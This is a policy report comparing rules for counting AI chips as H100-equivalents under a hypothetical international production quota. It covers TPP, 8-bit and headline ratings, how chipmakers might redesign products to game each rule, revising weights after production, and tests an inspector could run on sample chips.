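Developers can estimate a model's total training compute by tracking chip use or by calculating the operations from the model's architecture, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. For DeepSeek-V3, both methods give about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP if the chip-use calculation pairs the BF16 rating with 39% utilisation, or the FP8 rating with 19%. A developer who combined the FP8 rating with 39% utilisation would report 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the true figure. A rule based on chip use should therefore require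 developers to state the number format used for both the peak rating and the utilisation figure.

A counting mistake matters less here than under a treaty that bans training above a fixed number, because the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption and the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other criteria.

### Epoch AI's 8-bit unit

Epoch AI also counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, but defines the unit differently from the treaty. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit rate by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. One million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used this method to put the world's total capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

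Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that developers now widely use 8-bit formats for inference and that major laboratories also train in them. It chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and a familiar chip is easier for readers to picture than a total in operations per second. Counting capacity also captures growth that counting chips would miss. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled because the mix shifted to faster chips.

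By Epoch AI's definition, a Rubin is 17.5/1.98 = 8.8 H100-equivalents, the same as by TPP. A B300 is 2.3 H100-equivalents in 8 bits but 3.4 by TPP, because only TPP counts the chip's faster FP4 mode. Epoch AI acknowledges such differences but says the choice doesn't matter in most cases, since peak speed usually rises in inverse proportion to bit width.

The exceptions now account for much of the market. Epoch AI measures performance in TPP and finds that a dollar spent on GB300s in the last quarter of 2025 bought 32% more performance than one spent on GB200s. Without its 1.5-fold advantage in FP4, the GB300 offers about 12% less performance per dollar than the GB200. Buyers spent $32 billion on GB300s that quarter, more than half of the total in Epoch AI's data. Counting the GB300 in 8 bits, with the other chips' figures unchanged, would lower the quarter's average performance per dollar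 by about 18%.

Either unit can be reasonable for a database, because researchers can recalculate the figures when practice changes. A treaty's members would have to negotiate any change, and each would know whether the change would raise or lower the count of its own chips.

In November 2026, Epoch AI added a measure for inference, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. By this index, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

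## One quota counted under six rules

Suppose an international agreement caps the world's yearly production of AI chips at one million H100-equivalents. That would be a severe cut, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will produce 23 million in 2026. The size of the quota doesn't affect the comparison below, because doubling it would double every chip count.

A chip's weight is its rating divided by the H100's rating on the same measure. The number of chips allowed is one million divided by that weight. For Rubin, with speeds in trillions of operations per second:

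| Rule | Rubin ÷ H100 | Weight | Rubins allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit rate | 4,000 / 989 | 4.0 | 247,000 |
| Dense 8-bit rate | 17,500 / 1,979 | 8.8 | 113,000 |
| Fastest dense rate in any format | 35,000 / 1,979 | 17.7 | 57,000 |
| TPP | 140,000 / 15,840 | 8.8 | 113,000 |
| Advertised headline | 50,000 / 3,958 | 12.6 | 79,000 |
| Delivered rate | estimated from tests | 4 to 18 | 57,000 to 240,000 |

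The fastest-rate rule uses each rating without adjustment, so an FP4 operation on Rubin counts as much as an FP8 operation on the H100.

If the industry made only Rubins, their combined FP8 speed would equal that of 2.2 million H100s under the 16-bit rule, one million under the 8-bit rule or TPP, 700,000 under the headline rule and 500,000 under the fastest-rate rule. If an agreement limited "H100-equivalents" without specifying a counting rule, parties could disagree by more than a factor of four about how much FP8 speed it allowed.

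The next table gives the weights of five chips. The Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026, is Huawei's most powerful AI chip. Lockwood, who publishes reference notes on AI hardware, lists its fastest version at 547 trillion operations per second in BF16, 1,034 in FP8 and 2,007 in MXFP4.

| Rule | H100 | H20 | Ascend 950DT | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit rate | 1 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
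| Dense 8-bit rate | 1 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| Fastest dense rate | 1 | 0.15 | 1.01 | 6.8 | 17.7 |
| TPP | 1 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
| Advertised headline | 1 | 0.15* | 0.51 | 4.5 | 12.6 |
| Delivered rate | 1 | 0.15 to 1.2 | up to 1.2 | 3 to 8 | 4 to 18 |

*Assumes a sparse FP8 headline, as for the H100.

The choice of rule barely matters for the H20, which has the same formats as the H100 and about 15% of its speed in each. But it greatly affects the balance between American and Chinese chips. One Rubin uses as much quota as 7 Ascends under the 16-bit rule, 16 under TPP and 25 under the headline rule. The headline rule favors Huawei most because Nvidia's headline figure includes sparsity and Huawei's does not. Each government could easily work out which rule favors its own industry.

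### Estimating the delivered rate

No published test runs all five chips on the same workload with equally mature software, so the delivered rates have to come from chains of comparisons.

The MLPerf training results described earlier allow two estimates of Rubin's speed relative to Hopper, the H100's generation. The GB200 trained Llama 3.1 405B 2.2 times as fast as Hopper chips, and Rubin was 1.9 to 2.7 times as fast as the GB200 on other models. Multiplying these gives 4.2 to 6. The GB300 was more than 4 times as fast as Hopper, and Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the GB300, which gives 5.6 to 8. Both estimates mix models, cluster sizes and MLPerf rounds, and the newer rounds had better software, so the combined range of 4 to 8 probably overstates Rubin's speedup. The same tests put the GB300 at 3 to 4 times Hopper's speed.

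Counting chips by inference performance gives higher figures. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once. The index assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. By this index, a GB300 is worth 8 H200s and Rubin is worth about 2.2 GB300s, so Rubin would be worth about 18 H200s.

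The index models hardware and leaves out software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, the GB300's throughput was about half the modelled figure. If the H200 came closer to its own modelled figure, the GB300 might be worth only 4 H200s and Rubin about 9.

Measured results support the lower end. AIwire (2025) reported that a 72-chip GB200 rack served Llama 3.1 405B up to 30 times as fast as an eight-chip H200 server. The rack has nine times as many chips, so each GB200 was up to 3.3 times as fast as an H200. In NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a table of MLPerf inference results, the GB300 is 1.26 times as fast per chip as the GB200 on the same model. Together, these figures make a GB300 up to 4.2 times as fast as an H200.

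The H200 is as fast as the H100 at arithmetic but has more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth. An H100 would do worse than an H200 on such workloads, so Rubin's weight relative to an H100 should be somewhat higher than 9 to 18.

The estimates for the H20 and the Ascend are calculations. If an H20 trains at the same utilisation as an H100, its weight is 0.15. When it generates text in small batches, its weight can reach 1.2, the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths. The Ascend 950DT also has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so its weight has the same upper limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall further short of their ratings than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is much less mature.

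The delivered-rate rule therefore spans nearly the same range for Rubin as all the paper ratings together. Most of that spread comes from choosing between training and long-context inference as the workload, and measurements cannot determine which to choose.

### What each rule would reward

Nobody has imposed a production quota on AI chips, so there is no record of how makers respond to one. The closest evidence comes from export controls. Nvidia designed the H20 and the RTX 4090D to score just below US limits, which shows that a large maker will redesign products around a formula when its sales depend on it.

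Existing chips show which changes are technically easy. Huawei sells the die in the Ascend 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 working matrix cores, according to Lockwood, so selling a chip with part of its circuits switched off is routine. Nvidia's changes to the B300 show that a maker can also reduce throughput in some formats to raise it in another, though Nvidia presumably did so to suit customers. No maker is known to have removed a number format to lower a regulatory score.

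The effects in the next table are predictions based on arithmetic. Each row shows a change that would let a maker sell more chips, or faster ones, under the same quota.

| Rule | Change a maker might make | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit rate | Halve Rubin's BF16 speed | 247,000 chips become 495,000 |
| Dense 8-bit rate | Add speed only in FP4, as on the B300 | 50% more FP4 speed at no cost in quota |
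| Fastest dense rate | Disable FP4 on the B300 | 147,000 chips become 440,000 |
| TPP | Slow the B300's FP4 to twice its FP8 rate | 293,000 chips become 440,000 |
| Advertised headline | Advertise Rubin's dense rate | 79,000 chips become 113,000 |
| Delivered rate | Submit slow software for the test | Several times as many chips |

The 16-bit rule protects least against redesign, because if a chipmaker cut a chip's BF16 speed, customers could recover much of it by emulating BF16 in FP8. A quota filled with Rubins redesigned to run BF16 at half speed would have the FP8 speed of 4.4 million H100s.

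If a quota counts 8-bit operations, makers have less to gain from disabling FP8, because developers of large models use it heavily. But the regulator would need a rule for chips without FP8. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate for these chips, such as Huawei's older Ascend 910C. If a quota did the same, a Rubin with FP8 disabled would count as 4.0 units instead of 8.8, but could still serve 4-bit models at full speed using FP4.

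The fastest-rate rule would push makers to drop FP4. Disabling FP4 would halve Rubin's weight and cut the B300's to a third, while customers who train in FP8 or BF16 would lose nothing. If the quota was meant to limit training, the rule would fail, because a full quota of B300s would have three times as much total FP8 speed with FP4 disabled.

TPP counts only a chip's highest-scoring format, so the other formats can get faster, up to that score, without raising the chip's count. Nvidia could raise Rubin's BF16 speed from 4 to 8.75 PF without using more quota.

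Under the headline rule, a maker can lower a chip's weight without changing the hardware. If Nvidia advertised only Rubin's dense FP8 rate, the chip's weight would drop to 4.4 and the quota would allow 226,000 chips. Makers also change their headline claims to suit the comparison. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei advertised its Atlas 350 card as delivering 1.56 PF in FP4 and being 2.87 times as fast as the H20. It noted that the second claim can't be verified, since the H20 doesn't support FP4. The ratio of the two products' BF16 rates (425 to 148 trillion) is also 2.87, so Huawei probably compared those.

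Energy claims vary even more. Nvidia has credited Rubin with 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, according to Epoch AI, and with up to 10 times its agentic throughput per unit of energy. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), also from Nvidia, gives up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on coding agents. Each of the three figures could be correct for some workload.

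The first four rules don't count sparsity, so makers would have a reason to seek further gains there. None of the five rating rules counts memory bandwidth or circuits that don't multiply matrices. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia doubled the speed at which Blackwell Ultra, the B300's generation, computes the exponentials needed for attention, and Rubin doubles it again in 16-bit formats. Neither gain appears in any FLOP/s rating. Nvidia made these improvements without a quota, and a quota would give it more reason to make them.

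### Four ways to justify a weight

**Bits.** The Bureau of Industry and Security uses bit width to calculate TPP, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty follows it. This rule is practical because a regulator needs only the data sheet, and chipmakers can't easily use a chip's rating in one format to hide its rating in another. It also fits the many chips whose speed doubles when the bit width halves.

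A drawback of TPP is that it weights operations by bit width, which doesn't determine how useful they are. It gives a 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one, but the evidence on training with NVFP4 suggested that an average operation in such a run is worth about two thirds of a BF16 operation.

This matters less for whole chips than for single operations. The earlier estimate for a Rubin training mostly in NVFP4, with sensitive layers in FP8 and an allowance for the higher loss, was about 21 PF, or 10 or 11 H100-equivalents. By TPP it is 8.8. The same calculation gives the B300 about 3.6 H100-equivalents, compared with 3.4 by TPP. TPP undervalues each 4-bit operation, but it also leaves out the work that has to run in wider formats. The two errors roughly cancel on these chips but might not on the next generation.

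**Silicon area.** No source proposes weighting a quota by the silicon a chip uses, but the idea has some appeal because die area is hard to fake, an inspector can measure it with a ruler, and switching off a format doesn't change it. Fab capacity for advanced wafers is also one of the things a production quota would constrain.

Counting chips by die area gives poor results. A Rubin has two dies, each at most about 850 square millimetres, so it would count as no more than about 2.1 H100s. The quota would allow at least 480,000 Rubins, more than any rule in the table allows. The Ascend 950's two dies total about 800 square millimetres, nearly the same area as the H100's single die, although the chip is about half as fast. Epoch AI puts the transistor density of the process Nvidia uses for Rubin at about twice that of the best process at SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer. An area rule would reward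 whoever has the best factories and designs, which is the problem performance weighting was supposed to solve.

A regulator could instead weight each operation by the area of its multiplier. The rule of squares makes an FP8 operation worth a quarter of a BF16 one, so Rubin's highest score would come from FP8 and equal 4.4 H100s, close to the result of the 16-bit rule. This approach shares that rule's weakness of giving narrow formats very little weight just as developers are adopting them.

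**Usefulness for training.** If a quota is meant to slow the training of more capable models, it should weight each chip by how much training it can do. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared chips this way for export policy. It estimated that Chinese laboratories with access to Hopper chips could build training supercomputers as capable as American ones at 50% extra cost. Comparing costs takes into account that a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them.

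Weighting formats by usefulness is difficult because usefulness changes quickly. IFP wrote that some US laboratories might use Blackwell's FP4 features in 2026 but that there was "not yet evidence" of anyone doing so at scale. Nvidia has since trained a 550-billion-parameter model mostly in NVFP4. A weight of zero for FP4 would have seemed defensible when IFP wrote and wrong a year later. A format's usefulness for training is also a poor guide to its usefulness for inference, which now takes up much of the world's chip capacity and is part of reinforcement learning.

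**Measured speed.** Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal allows for benchmarks, which can rank chips in the opposite order from their ratings. By TPP, AMD's MI355X is worth 1.7 B200s, but on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in FP4, SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* lists 91 tokens per second for the MI355X and 255 for the B200 when each user gets 75 tokens per second.

The answer depends on how fast each user wants the tokens. In the same comparison, the B300 was 3% slower than the B200, but it leads at 100 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a setup in which raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200. A SemiWiki forum summary of SemiAnalysis' tests puts Blackwell racks at up to roughly 100 times the H100's throughput at high speeds per user. That source is weak, but the figure is plausible for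 an operating point where the H100 can barely run the model. A regulator who chose that operating point would give Blackwell chips a weight near 100.

Software also affects measured speed. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests in which a GB300 produced 1,920 tokens per second with one serving program and 9,228 with another, at about the same speed per user. AIwire reported that the H100's throughput on Llama 2 70B rose by half in a year, long after Nvidia had designed the chip. Anyone writing a quota based on measured speed would have to specify whose software counts, and on what date.

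### Combining several ratings

One response is to give each chip two ratings, one for training and one for inference, and cap both. No source proposes this for a production quota, but two do something similar. Epoch AI publishes its inference index alongside a count based on 8-bit speed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule requires a chip to stay below limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth.

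Memory bandwidth could serve as a rough inference rating, since it needs no choice of model or software. Suppose that the quota allows the TPP of one million H100s and also their combined bandwidth of 3.35 million TB/s:

| Chip | Allowed by TPP | Allowed by bandwidth | Allowed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 6,700,000 | 840,000 | 840,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,810,000 | 840,000 | 840,000 |
| B300 | 293,000 | 419,000 | 293,000 |
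| Rubin | 113,000 | 152,000 | 113,000 |

The second cap changes nothing for the B300 and Rubin but cuts the number of H20s the quota allows to one-eighth. It would remove most of the reward for building chips with little arithmetic and fast memory. It would also halve the number of Ascends, so China would have a reason to oppose it.

A quota could also count each chip by its highest rating. CTP did this across word lengths, TPP does it across formats, and the If Anyone Builds It version of the draft treaty does it for training runs. Extending the principle from arithmetic to memory is this report's analysis, not an existing proposal.

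Two caps and a highest-rating rule give the same result if the industry makes only one kind of chip, but not if it makes several. After producing 100,000 Rubins, the industry could also make 288,000 H20s under the two caps, because Rubins use up the TPP cap faster than the bandwidth cap and leave bandwidth to spare. Under the highest-rating rule, it could make only 97,000, because each H20 would count by its bandwidth against a single total. The two caps let makers match different chips to different jobs. The highest-rating rule is stricter, and it is easier to administer because each chip still has one weight.

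A fixed basket would test each chip on a set of workloads and average the results. Bell wanted something similar for export controls, but nobody has published a basket for an AI chip quota. A small trial is possible with Nvidia's MLPerf table, which lists eight models for which both the B200 and B300 have results on eight-chip servers without a latency limit.

| Model | B300 speed relative to B200 |
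|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.46 |
| Wan2.2 (video generation) | 1.28 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.04 |
| Whisper (speech recognition) | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.99 |

The geometric mean, which treats a doubling and a halving as equal and opposite, is 1.15. The 8-bit rule gives the B300 the same weight as the B200, while TPP gives it 1.5 times as much, so the 8-bit rule is closer on this basket. But different companies submitted the results, sometimes using different serving programs. The average also depends on which models are included, and a basket of only Llama 3.1 405B would have supported TPP.

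Whoever chooses the basket therefore chooses the weights, and the choice goes out of date. SemiAnalysis warns in *About InferenceX* that static benchmarks quickly become obsolete and that entrants often submit software built for the test. It also argues that agents need different tests from older benchmarks, because much of each prompt repeats earlier text and the system has to store and move large caches. Benchmark companies have started to respond. In November, NVIDIA (2026) published Rubin results for agentic inference on a new test, MLPerf Endpoints. Another benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can support at set response speeds. According to NVIDIA, AA-AgentPerf keeps its test set private to prevent tuning.

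Secrecy guards against inflated results but not against the deliberately slow software that a quota would encourage. A regulator could reduce that risk by letting customers and rival companies submit software, then using the fastest valid result.

### Revising weights after production

A format can become useful years after the chips that support it were made. Suppose a regulator adopts the 8-bit rule because it thinks FP4 is useless for training, and makers fill one year's quota with 440,000 B300s. Researchers then find a training method that makes FP4 worth as much as TPP implies. Each B300's weight rises from 2.27 to 3.41, so the same chips are then equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

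The regulator has three main options, none of which comes from a published proposal:

- It can apply the new weight only to chips made afterwards. This is simple and predictable, but it rewards makers for building in formats that don't count yet.
- It can deduct the increase from future quotas. In this example the increase is 500,000 units, which would take 10% of the quota for five years. Makers would bear the risk that a format becomes useful and would have a reason to leave out formats their customers don't need.
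- It can count every format that the hardware supports from the start. TPP does this, so the discovery would not change the B300's weight. Until the discovery, though, the quota would overstate what the chips can do in training.

Counting formats from the start avoids most retroactive changes, but TPP's weights would still need revising if training in FP4 proved more useful than its bit width implies. The rule should also define formats by the width of their inputs, not by name, because a list that named only MXFP4 and NVFP4 would miss HiF4, Huawei's own 4-bit format, which the company's next chip, the Ascend 960, will support.

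Any revision is easier if the regulator has recorded each chip's speed in every format, its memory bandwidth and the number produced, because the regulator can then recalculate the total with simple arithmetic. The January 2026 export rule starts such a record. It requires applicants to report how many units they have shipped in the United States, five hardware specifications and the reason for any change to a model's specifications since its launch.

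If better software makes every chip 30% faster, the regulator can lower the whole quota without changing the weights. The weights need to change only when a development helps some chips more than others, as FP4 training would.

If a maker disables a format and restores it after the count, the regulator could then deduct the extra capacity from the maker's quota, following the APP rules on upgrades. If customers could restore the format themselves, the chip should count at its full speed from the start.

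### What an inspector could test

The January 2026 export rule requires the laboratory to confirm that each specification is "at or below" the declared figure. A speed test can disprove such a declaration but can't fully prove it, because chips usually run below their true peak.

An inspector with a sample chip and the design documents could narrow the gap:

1. Multiply large dense matrices in every format that the chip accepts and record the highest speed. This gives a minimum for each rate.
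2. Count the arithmetic units in the design, multiply by the operations each completes per clock tick and by the highest clock speed the chip allows, and compare the result with the declared peak.
3. Check the answers for hidden sparsity. If every number in both matrices is 1, a chip that drops two of every four will return half of the correct sum.
4. Time large transfers to and from memory to find the bandwidth.
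5. Run instructions for each format that the maker claims to have disabled.

The last test shows only that the format is unavailable with the present firmware. To find out whether a later update could restore it, the inspector would need to know how the maker disabled it. A cautious regulator would give credit only for permanent changes, such as cutting a connection in the silicon, and not for a software setting that could be reversed.

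The inspector also needs to check power settings. The export rule requires applicants to report a chip's peak power consumption at its maximum TPP, and the inspector can compare that figure with the power the sample draws in the test. If the sample draws much less power than its circuits and cooling are designed for, the maker may have capped its clock speed for the inspection.

These tests work for dense ratings and memory bandwidth, because neither depends on how well anyone has tuned a model. They could also confirm that a sparse mode exists and how fast it runs, but not whether a model keeps its accuracy when using it. A delivered rate is the hardest to certify, because the inspector can reproduce a submitted result by running the maker's software but can't show that no faster software exists.
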